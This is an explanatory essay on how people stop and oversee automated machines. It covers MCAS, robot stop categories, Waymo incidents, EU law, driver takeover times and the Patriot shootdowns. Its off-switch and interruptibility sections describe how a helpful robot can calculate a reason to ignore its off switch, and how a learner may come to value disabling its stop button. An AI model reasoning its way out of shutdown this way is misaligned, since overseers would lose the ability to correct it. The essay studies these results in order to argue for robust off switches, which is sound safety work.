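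The arbiter decides whether the software or the pilot prevails by checking the sensors against estimates of what they should read, and does not assess the pilot directly. One method calculates the angle of attack from the aircraft's motion through the air, and another from a model of the aircraft, using its lift, speed and altitude. If the two estimates agree, the arbiter compares each sensor with them and discards any that is too far off. The software may move the stabiliser only if a remaining reading indicates a stall. If no reading remains, the software has no data to act on, and the pilot keeps control.

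Curran and colleagues compared the three designs in a flight simulator, with scripts in place of human pilots. The figures show where the aircraft stopped being recoverable:

| Test | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | SA-MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's delay after a false sensor reading | 2.8 seconds | No failure | No failure |
| Pitch angle to which the pilot raised the nose | 51.5° | 46.3° | 51.5° |
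| Pilot's delay in a stall | 5.6 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 5.6 seconds |

Judging by these results, the arbiter resists a bad sensor as the redesign does but, like the original, helps the pilot more in a stall. Because it can activate repeatedly, it gives the pilot 44% more time to respond than the redesign does.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The simulated pilot corrected the trim with the hand wheel at 3.5 turns a second, but by the paper's calculation, keeping up with MCAS takes about 4.1. The simulated pilot was therefore bound to lose to the original design over time, whereas the real crews also had electric trim. The simulation also repeated MCAS after a fixed interval, without needing a pilot's trim input to reset it. The sensor-error tests put a fault in only one of the two sensors, so the claim that SA-MCAS can cope with a double failure rests mainly on its design.

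The advantage in a stall matters less if MCAS was not meant to rescue a stalling aircraft. The FAA describes MCAS as a function for control feel, whereas Curran and colleagues treat stall prevention as its main job. FAA tests found that the redesigned 737 MAX had acceptable stall behaviour with or without MCAS.

SA-MCAS could not recover from some stalls when the pilot took longer than about six seconds to respond, and its designers say it would need more authority to do so. They also recommend that pilots be able to switch the arbiter off, which would leave the final decision with the pilot. They acknowledge that this may seem to contradict their original aim.

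### The off-switch game

The arbiter decides whether the software may act. A more capable machine might make that decision itself, by working out whether it is better to act or to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models this choice mathematically. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is the best result for the person, but it is uncertain how good the action is.

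Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a perfect judge, who would allow every good action and stop every bad one, has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. More generally, if U is the value of the action, deferring to a perfect judge yields the larger of U and 0. On average, this is never worse than always acting or always switching off.

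A judge who is wrong 20% of the time allows only 80% of the good actions, which contributes 0.9 × 0.8 × 10, or 7.2. The judge also allows 20% of the bad ones, which subtracts 0.1 × 0.2 × 20, or 0.4. Deferring is then worth 6.8, slightly less than acting. The robot therefore has a reason to ignore its off switch even though it is trying to help. In this example, it has that reason once the judge is wrong more than about 18% of the time.

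The kind of error and the severity of the bad outcome also matter. Deferring to a judge who catches every bad action but wrongly stops 20% of the good ones is worth 7.2, which is more than acting is worth. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −20, acting is worth −1, while deferring to the judge who makes both kinds of error is worth 5.2.

The result depends heavily on the robot's estimate of how likely its action is to cause harm. With the judge who errs 20% of the time, the robot should act if its estimate is below one in nine and defer if it is above. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge. MCAS made no such calculation, but its rule had the same effect as certainty because it included no estimate of the chance that the sensor was wrong.

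Suppose the robot believes the chance of harm is 10% when it is really 30%. It acts, with a true expected value of 1, when deferring to the fallible judge would have been worth 4.4. Misspecified machines need correction most, but they may calculate that it is unnecessary. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) raised a related objection, showing that errors in how designers specify the robot's beliefs or goals can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

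This favours an off switch that works whatever the machine calculates. If the robot's 10% estimate is right, always deferring to the person loses only 0.2, but if the true figure is 30%, it gains 3.4. Always deferring is therefore better on average if the chance that the true figure is 30% is more than about 6%. The case is weaker when the person cannot judge in time, as with an unconscious fighter pilot.

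### How interruptions can bias a learning machine

A machine that learns from experience raises a further problem, because each interruption becomes part of that experience. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studied this in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward. They describe a robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying earns more reward because it is more important, but when it rains, a person shuts the robot down and takes it inside. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors even on dry days.

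Suppose a robot's outdoor trips are worth 10 and its indoor work is worth 6, but a person cuts half the trips short, which makes those trips worth 0. The average trip is then worth 5, so the robot learns to prefer indoor work. If it could disable its stop button, it might also learn that trips with the button disabled are worth 10.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if the interruptions do not change the behaviour it eventually settles on. Whether a learner has this property can depend on a small detail of how it updates its estimates. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action by adding the immediate reward, r, to the value of what comes next, reduced by a discount factor, γ, that gives later rewards less weight:

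Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Suppose stepping outside earns no reward by itself and γ is 1. Once outside, continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning values stepping outside at 10, because continuing is the best next action even when someone forces the robot to stop. Sarsa values it at 5, because it averages the forced stops with the completed trips. So Q-learning sends the robot outside, while Sarsa keeps it indoors. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not, and they gave a modified Sarsa that is.

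The proof applies to the robot's long-run behavior and requires enough uninterrupted attempts for the robot to learn the value of continuing. It also treats an interruption as a forced change of action. If the program instead recorded each stop as a penalty for going outside, the bias would return.

Safe interruptibility also has a drawback, because a robot that learns nothing from being stopped will keep going out in the rain. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the person's decision to stop the robot is evidence that the action was bad. A designer can keep both benefits by excluding the stop from the robot's learning and supplying the reason for it separately, for instance by giving the robot a rain sensor and a lower reward for wet boxes.

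## Stop controls on robots and vehicles

An off switch that works regardless of what the machine calculates must also stop the machine without hurting anyone. On a factory machine, the emergency stop button is usually part of a circuit that carries current all the time. Pressing the button forces its contacts apart and interrupts the current. Relays then disconnect the motors, or the motor drives stop producing torque, and springs close the brakes, which need power to stay open. A cut cable also interrupts the current, so it stops the machine instead of disabling the button.

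Removing power does not by itself remove motion. Suppose a heavy drum turns at 3,000 revolutions a minute (rpm) and friction slows it by 50 rpm every second. It will coast for a full minute after the power goes off. If the motor brakes it by 600 rpm every second, the drum stops in five seconds, but the motor needs power to do this. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three stop categories:

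| Category | What happens | A machine it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off immediately | A small conveyor belt, which friction stops almost at once |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest, then the power goes off | A large centrifuge, which would otherwise coast for a long time |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest and keep their power | A machine tool that holds its position during a pause |

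A category 1 stop relies on the motor and its drive to bring the machine to rest. In case they fail, a designer can add a timer that cuts the power after a few seconds even if the machine is still moving.

A stop that reaches only the planning software is weaker than any of these. Gao and colleagues note that some robots carry out one sequence of actions while computing the next, to avoid pausing in between. If a sequence lasts a second and the gripper moves at half a metre per second, a command that only blocks the next sequence could let the gripper travel another half metre.

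### Stopping, enabling and resetting

An *emergency stop* is for a danger that a person has noticed. It must be a category 0 or category 1 stop, so the motors end up without power and a later software error can't move them. A *protective stop* is usually automatic. It halts the machine when, for example, someone opens a guard or walks through a light beam, and it keeps the machine's place in its program so work can resume easily. It can be a category 2 stop if a separate safety function checks that the machine stays still.

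A protective stop works only if the machine comes to rest before the person reaches it. Safety engineers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If a robot arm takes half a second to stop, including the sensor's reaction time, a person can walk 0.8 metres before it stops. A light beam that triggers the stop must therefore be at least 0.8 metres from the arm, plus an allowance for how far someone can reach past the beam before it detects them.

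Technicians sometimes have to work beside a moving robot, such as when they teach it a new path. They hold a *three-position enabling switch*, which lets the robot move only while they press it halfway. The robot stops if they let go or squeeze hard, because a startled person may do either. After a hard squeeze, the technician must release the switch completely before a half-press will work again.

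The emergency stop button latches when someone presses it. Releasing it, often by twisting, is called a *reset* and only ends the stop command. The machine stays still until someone gives a separate start command, which prevents surprise restarts like that of the overheated motor described earlier. If a fence surrounds the machine, the reset button belongs outside the fence, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is still inside.

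These controls work less well for cars. A car on a freeway keeps rolling when its power is cut, so a robotaxi needs a controlled stop, and its safety then depends on where it stops. Pulling over to a safer place can itself do harm, as the Cruise manoeuvre did.

### Robots that fall without power

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints and moving its feet. If the power goes off, it falls. Treat the robot as a rigid, uniform rod of mass m and height L that topples from nearly upright. Its potential energy, mgL/2, turns into energy of rotation, mL²ω²/6, where ω is its rate of rotation and g is the acceleration of gravity. Setting the two equal gives the speed at which the top hits the floor:

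v = ωL = √(3gL)

If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid rod, its head hits the ground at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. If it starts from a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. At 60 kilograms, the robot releases about 500 joules. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, so it would land differently, but the fall would release the same energy.

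A category 0 stop can therefore be the most dangerous choice for anyone standing close. With a category 1 stop, the robot could kneel or sit before losing power. If this lowered its centre of mass from 85 centimetres to 35, a fall from there would release almost 60% less energy. But kneeling requires working sensors, motors and software, and a fault in one of them may be the reason someone pressed the button. The robot may also be on stairs, or have a person trapped beneath it. A category 2 stop would keep the robot standing, but nobody could rely on it to stay still because it might have to step sideways to keep its balance.

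Boston Dynamics provides two kinds of stop in the software for its four-legged robot Spot. One cuts motor power immediately, and the other lets the robot settle onto the ground first. Whoever sends the command must choose between them and may not know whether the robot can still settle. A designer could instead have the robot try to settle, then cut the power after a deadline whether or not it has succeeded.

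Existing standards do not solve this problem. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. Its approach to stopping works well for an arm bolted to the floor, because brakes hold the arm when the power goes off. ISO 25785-1, which was still a draft in 2025, is meant to cover mobile industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or on wheels. That year, a study group of the engineering society IEEE also called for agreed ways to measure the stability of such robots.

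Researchers have worked on controlled falls for more than 20 years. *UKEMI* (Fujiwara and colleagues, 2002) describes a way for a humanoid to fall with less damage to itself. *Safe Fall* (Yun, Goswami and Sakagami, 2009) describes a controller, tested on a simulated humanoid, that was meant to protect people and objects nearby. A toppling robot rotates about the edge of its feet, so when the controller predicted a fall, it made the robot take a step to change the direction of the fall. In 2025 Agility Robotics announced a category 1 stop for its two-legged warehouse robot, Digit, but an announcement is not evidence of how often a stop ends in a fall. As with the alcohol detector, showing that fewer than one stop in 1,000 ends in a fall would take about 3,000 tests without a fall, spread over different floors, loads and component faults.

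### Pausing instead of shutting down

Many problems with a machine call for a small correction, not an emergency stop that ends the process. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) calls such a correction an *intervention*, in which a person temporarily changes what an automated process does and the automation then resumes.

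Herrmann's main example is a car that parks itself. If the driver sees a group of small children coming, they can pause the car until the children have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, the driver can briefly take over the steering, or tell the car to turn back earlier than usual this once. Pausing takes the least mental effort, taking control takes more, and adjusting a threshold takes the most. Herrmann argues that intervening should remain an exception. If people have to correct a machine routinely, its owner should replace or reconfigure it.

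People will plausibly use a brief correction, such as a pause, more readily than a full stop. Suppose an injury costs $500,000 and a full stop prevents it but loses $5,000 of production while the line restarts. A worker who weighed only these costs would press the stop button once the chance of injury exceeded 1%. If a pause would also prevent the injury and cost $50, the worker would use it once the chance exceeded 0.01%.

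The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Herrmann's argument rests on earlier literature and worked examples, not on an experiment comparing the two controls. In a 2006 survey, Germany's statutory accident insurers estimated that workers bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines at least some of the time. This supports the idea that people avoid safeguards when they interrupt work, but bypassing a guard is a different decision from pressing a stop button in an emergency.

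Inconvenience also can't explain every failure to press a stop button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and two briefly pulled at him, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did. Stopping the escalator would have barely inconvenienced the riders. They may not have noticed the button, or may have expected someone else to act, and a less inconvenient control would have changed neither.

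A factory could test the argument by giving some crews only a full stop and comparable crews both a full stop and a pause, then comparing how early each group acts. It would also have to record whether workers pause the robot when they should have cut the power. A paused robot may still have power in its motors, so a pause can't protect a mechanic who climbs inside.

The other risk is that a machine resumes automatically. Herrmann wants every intervention to end after a set time or event, so that users cannot forget to restore normal operation. That is convenient for a heating system, but a machine near people might resume when its timer runs out while a child is still in the way. A separate reset prevents this. A pause on such a machine should therefore end only when someone deliberately ends it, or when reliable evidence shows that the reason for it has gone.

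### A police officer's stop signal

TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian report on Waymo's recall filing 26E087, describes a robotaxi that started moving again too early on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle.

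Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Waymo's report to the regulator, appears to describe the same crash, although the exact day is blacked out. It places the collision in Austin, Texas, at 8 mph. An officer had directed the other driver into the intersection. Nobody was hurt, but both vehicles needed towing.

The robotaxi had recognised the officer's gesture and obeyed it, so better recognition alone would not have prevented the crash. The error was that the stop command lapsed when the officer disappeared from view. Mars Polar Lander had the opposite fault, because it kept a touchdown signal that it should have discarded. An officer's command stays in force until the officer ends it, unlike a sensor reading, which becomes less useful with age. The car still needs a way to proceed if the officer leaves without waving it on, such as waiting until it sees other traffic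 obeying the signals again, or asking a person.

Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September, according to TecnoAndroid, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times. The company filed the recall, which covers all 4,488 of its vehicles, on 19 November, more than six months after the crash.

The school-bus fault described earlier involved the same kind of early release. Waymo says it has received no citations for that fault since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is consistent with the violations recorded after the repair if most of them happened in the winter or if later ones did not lead to citations.

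### A police roadblock on the freeway

Officers also stop traffic with their vehicles. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes from experience a *traffic break*, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding back traffic while crews clear the road ahead. On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police closed that gap too. The California Highway Patrol said that several officers had to block the car with their cruisers and that the agency had no communication with the company about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

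The day before, three Waymos had driven into a construction zone on another freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The department said these incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections for similar incidents in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in its other markets too.

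Waymo's second recall of 19 November, number 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that the filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. Waymo had no permanent remedy at the time, so it kept the cars off freeways instead.

Officers and the DMV both had the authority to stop these cars. The officers stopped one car within moments, but only by blocking it with their own vehicles. The DMV stopped every driverless Waymo on the state's freeways at once, but only five days after the roadblock and almost six months after the first construction-zone incidents in May. If officers could reliably stop a single car with a gesture or a radio signal, they would not need to block it or wait for the DMV to act.

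### Who else may give the order

If a robotaxi obeys anyone who holds up a hand, people can misuse that power. Hogan asks what the car should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light. But checking identity takes time. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a car that blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes after a fatal gas explosion. A remote dispatcher reportedly delayed moving it by asking for an officer's identification.

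A designer can require different evidence for different commands. An impostor who orders a car to stop usually just delays the passenger, but one who orders it into an intersection against the signal can kill someone. So a car might obey anyone who signals it to stop, but move against a red light only for someone it has good reason to believe is an officer. An order to clear the way for an ambulance carries a risk between these two, and the car could obey it without checking who gave it if the car can see that the new position is safe.

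Stopping can also cause harm. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Someone who wants to rob or harass a passenger could exploit a car that stops for anyone. Perez notes that stopping an escalator suddenly without cause can injure the riders.

Whether the public should have a stop button depends on how often people would misuse it and what each misuse would cost. Suppose a button on a delivery robot could prevent a $1 million injury once every ten years, and bystanders would press it in time on half of those occasions. The button is worth $50,000 a year, while weekly pranks costing $20 each would add up to about $1,000 a year. Now suppose the button is on a robotaxi that stops in a freeway lane, and one prank in 10,000 causes a death. At NHTSA's value for a death, each prank costs about $1,430 and weekly pranks cost about $74,000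 a year, so the button does more harm than good. These figures are invented, but they support giving the public easy access where a stop does little damage. For a faster vehicle, an outside button could work only at low speed.

### What European law requires

Two European Union laws contain general rules on stopping machines. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about robots. It requires stop controls to take priority over start controls, and a normal stop must end by cutting power to the motors. If the work requires the motors to stay powered, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped state. Most machines must also have an emergency stop that anyone nearby can see and reach quickly, and that stays engaged until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it may allow the machine to be restarted but must not restart it.

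The emergency stop must also act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. These demands can conflict for a balancing robot, because cutting power immediately may make it fall on someone. The Regulation does not require an emergency stop where one would not reduce the risk, but that exception would be hard to justify for a robot that could kneel before its power is cut.

Under the Regulation, the control systems of machines that learn or act autonomously must also keep them within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times. Autonomous mobile machines must let a remote supervisor receive information from them and stop them, restart them or move them to a safe position.

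Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. These duties were due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws.

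Neither the EU's Machinery Regulation nor its AI Act directly determines when a robotaxi must obey a police officer. The EU approves road vehicles under separate legislation. The Machinery Regulation does not cover vehicles approved this way, and the AI Act's requirements would have to be applied to them through that legislation.

### Who may stop it, and who answers for a wrong stop

Perez argues that stopping a system depends on legal authority as much as on engineering. A law that requires a stop button does not settle who may press it, on what evidence, what counts as a safe state, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time. Perez examined 40 instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully set out how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

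The criticism applies less strongly in Europe, where the AI Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to have it overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. The Machinery Regulation also provides for a supervisor of autonomous mobile machines and has detailed rules on resetting them. But the AI Act lets the organisation using the system choose the overseers and gives bystanders no role, even though a bystander may be the only person who sees the danger.

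There is also a case for leaving these details out of general laws. It is safe to let anyone stop an escalator, but a chemical plant may have to shut down in a particular order, and a person who stops one pump at the wrong moment could cause a chemical release. A single rule about who may stop a machine would not suit both. A law could instead require each operator to name the people who may stop the machine, the evidence they need and the conditions for restarting it.

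For physical machines, the main gap may be technical means rather than legal authority. Perez also analysed 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, cases of physical harm mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of informational and economic harm mostly lacked a legal or institutional element. Two language models coded the incidents, and a database of harms probably leaves out many cases in which someone stopped the system early, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often people fail to stop a dangerous machine.

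Responsibility for a wrong stop is less clear than responsibility for a missing one. Suppose a warehouse worker presses the emergency stop because a humanoid seems about to hit a colleague. The robot would have stopped by itself, but the emergency stop cuts its power and it falls on the colleague. The manufacturer chose the category 0 stop, the employer decided that people would work beside the robot, and the worker pressed the button in good faith. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects, including those in software. The colleague could claim under it by showing that a robot which falls on people when someone stops it is defective. If a court found that falling was the safest response available, the claim against the manufacturer would fail, and national law on employers' duties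 and negligence would decide who, if anyone, had to pay.

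## Whether a person can judge and act in time

A stop control is useful only if somebody uses it before the harm becomes unavoidable. That person has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and move a hand or foot, and the machine then needs time to respond. Together these steps have to fit into a time budget:

noticing + understanding + deciding + moving + machine's response < time until the last useful moment

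The last moment when a person can prevent harm comes before the harm occurs. A car at 70 mph needs about 70 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who starts braking 50 metres from a wall is therefore too late to avoid hitting it, although the car won't reach it for more than a second and a half.

Boeing assumed that pilots would counter MCAS within a short time, and two crews did not. The Cruise car in San Francisco moved off before its remote staff could make sense of the video, so they had no time to intervene.

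### How long drivers take to take over

Researchers have measured these times most thoroughly for drivers who take over from an automated car. In a typical experiment, the participant sits in a simulator and reads or plays a game while the car drives itself. The car then signals the participant to take over, perhaps because a crashed vehicle blocks the lane. *Takeover time* is the time from the signal, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

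*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each average was for one group under one set of conditions, and the mean of the averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. At 70 mph, a car travels 85 metres in 2.72 seconds, and another 70 metres if the driver then brakes to a stop. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

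Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, and some of the differences were large:

| Change in conditions | Change in mean takeover time | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Driver is holding a device | 1.33 seconds longer | 42 metres |
| Driver has more time available | 1.35 seconds longer | 42 metres |
| Driver has already taken over once | 1.00 second shorter | 31 metres |
| Request includes a sound, not only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds shorter | 44 metres |

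The last figure rests on five or fewer studies. The second figure shows that drivers partly choose their takeover time, since they respond more slowly when they have more time available. A designer therefore can't treat 2.72 seconds as the fastest that drivers can respond.

It also doesn't show how much time the slowest drivers need. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds describes the spread between group averages, which hide the slower drivers in each group. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual times could have been much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Suppose individual times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.4. Half the drivers then respond within 2.4 seconds, but one in 100 takes more than about 7.5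 seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph travels more than 230 metres.

A driver can also respond quickly but badly, because a startled driver may swerve before checking the next lane. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite judged that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over successfully, and another suggested ten. Both figures are far above the average takeover time because the driver has to understand the traffic as well as touch the controls.

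In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a later review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) define the *takeover buffer* as the notice a driver gets minus the time the driver needs to take over. If the car gives ten seconds' notice and the driver needs four, the buffer is six. They argue for a small positive buffer. A negative one forces the driver to act before being ready, but a very early request can look like a false alarm, and the driver may ignore it.

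Only five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles, reported by four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the pooled figure. These were test drivers, whose job was to watch the road and expect trouble, so the result does not show that an ordinary owner would be faster in a real car than in a simulator.

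Simulators leave out the danger of a real emergency and the months of uneventful driving that would come before it. Participants know that the researchers have probably arranged for something to happen within the hour. The one-second improvement on a second takeover suggests that this expectation matters, and for most owners a real emergency would be their first takeover.

### What watching does to the watcher

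In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this problem gets worse as machines improve. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. Operators' manual skills fade without practice, yet they have to take over in unusual conditions, which require more skill than normal. Bainbridge noted that process-plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no such preparation.

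She also doubted that anyone could watch effectively for long when almost nothing happens. Her evidence included Norman Mackworth's wartime experiments, in which people watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

People also watch a machine less closely when it has been consistently reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to control two simulated aircraft tasks by hand while automation monitored the engines. The volunteers caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. The effect disappeared when monitoring was their only task, so they had probably shifted their attention to the work that seemed to need it, which is reasonable only while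 the automation works.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task with instruments that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid, which they knew could make mistakes. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two thirds of the time, although the instruments contradicted it. The participants were not pilots, but the results show that a fairly good aid can make a person worse at catching the events it misses.

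False alarms can make people ignore a machine when it is right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. Someone who answers a quarter of the alarms, with no way of telling which are real, misses about three quarters of the real ones. Answering every alarm would often lead to less expected harm, even when most are false, but people don't necessarily do so.

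Experience outside the laboratory is more mixed. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of a possible collision. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more of the real ones or respond more slowly. They could check the danger on a radar display, and had often begun to deal with it before the alert, whereas the students could judge an alarm only by its past reliability. A supervisor who can quickly check independent evidence should therefore cope much better with false alarms than one who sees only the alarm.

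### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as hostile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal and would have threatened the battery. The Tornado's flight path met the criteria for this class, and the board considered those criteria much too broad. The battery also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed without warning its crew.

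The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had covered generic threats rather than the ones Iraq posed, and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. The equipment that would have linked them to other units was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. In effect, they had to judge the system's classification mostly from the evidence that had produced it. The board believed that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile aimed at them.

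On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command investigated and found that the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, found in a 2005 report that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. This suited the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, or about 4,600 sorties for each missile. If Patriot mistook one sortie in 4,600 for a ballistic missile, about half of its missile classifications would be wrong. There were even more chances for such an error because some 60 Patriot units could each observe the same aircraft many times.

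The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over major actions, better identification of friendly aircraft, and better data sharing. Identification and data sharing matter at least as much as operator control. An extra approval button gives a crew no new evidence, but with access to the right data the crew can use its minute to compare the track with a flight plan or another unit's radar.

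### Approval as a queue

One person may have a minute to make one decision, but when a team supervises many machines that each need approval before acting, hundreds of requests can queue up.

Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 160 arrive. The queue grows by 60 a minute, so after ten minutes 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait six minutes if the staff answer them in order. This delay can cause harm even if every answer is correct and takes only a few seconds to give. If arrivals then fall to 60 a minute, the staff will need 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

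A fleet of cars behaves slightly differently because a car waiting for an answer does not send another request. Suppose 800 cars each drive for five minutes between requests. At first they send 160 requests a minute, but the rate falls as cars stop to wait. The queue stops growing only when 300 cars, more than a third of the fleet, are waiting, because the 500 still moving then send 100 requests a minute, the same rate at which requests are answered. Each car then drives for five minutes and waits for three.

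### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may first send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and it waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed responses. The company had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new and much smaller.

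Waymo at first withheld the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, on 30 January, Waymo (2026) gave figures to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it manually.

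The robotaxis made more than 1,500 stops, almost two per car on average, although SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, describes the figure as the number of stalled cars. The count is an imperfect measure of the backlog because Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The filing does not include how many confirmation requests the cars sent or how long each one was pending.

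Some signals were dark by noon, but requests did not rise far above normal until about 5 p.m. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. If the queue had grown by 60 requests a minute for those 55 minutes, as in the earlier example, it would have reached 3,300, four times the number of cars in the area. The real queue could not have grown that long, because the cars would have stopped moving first.

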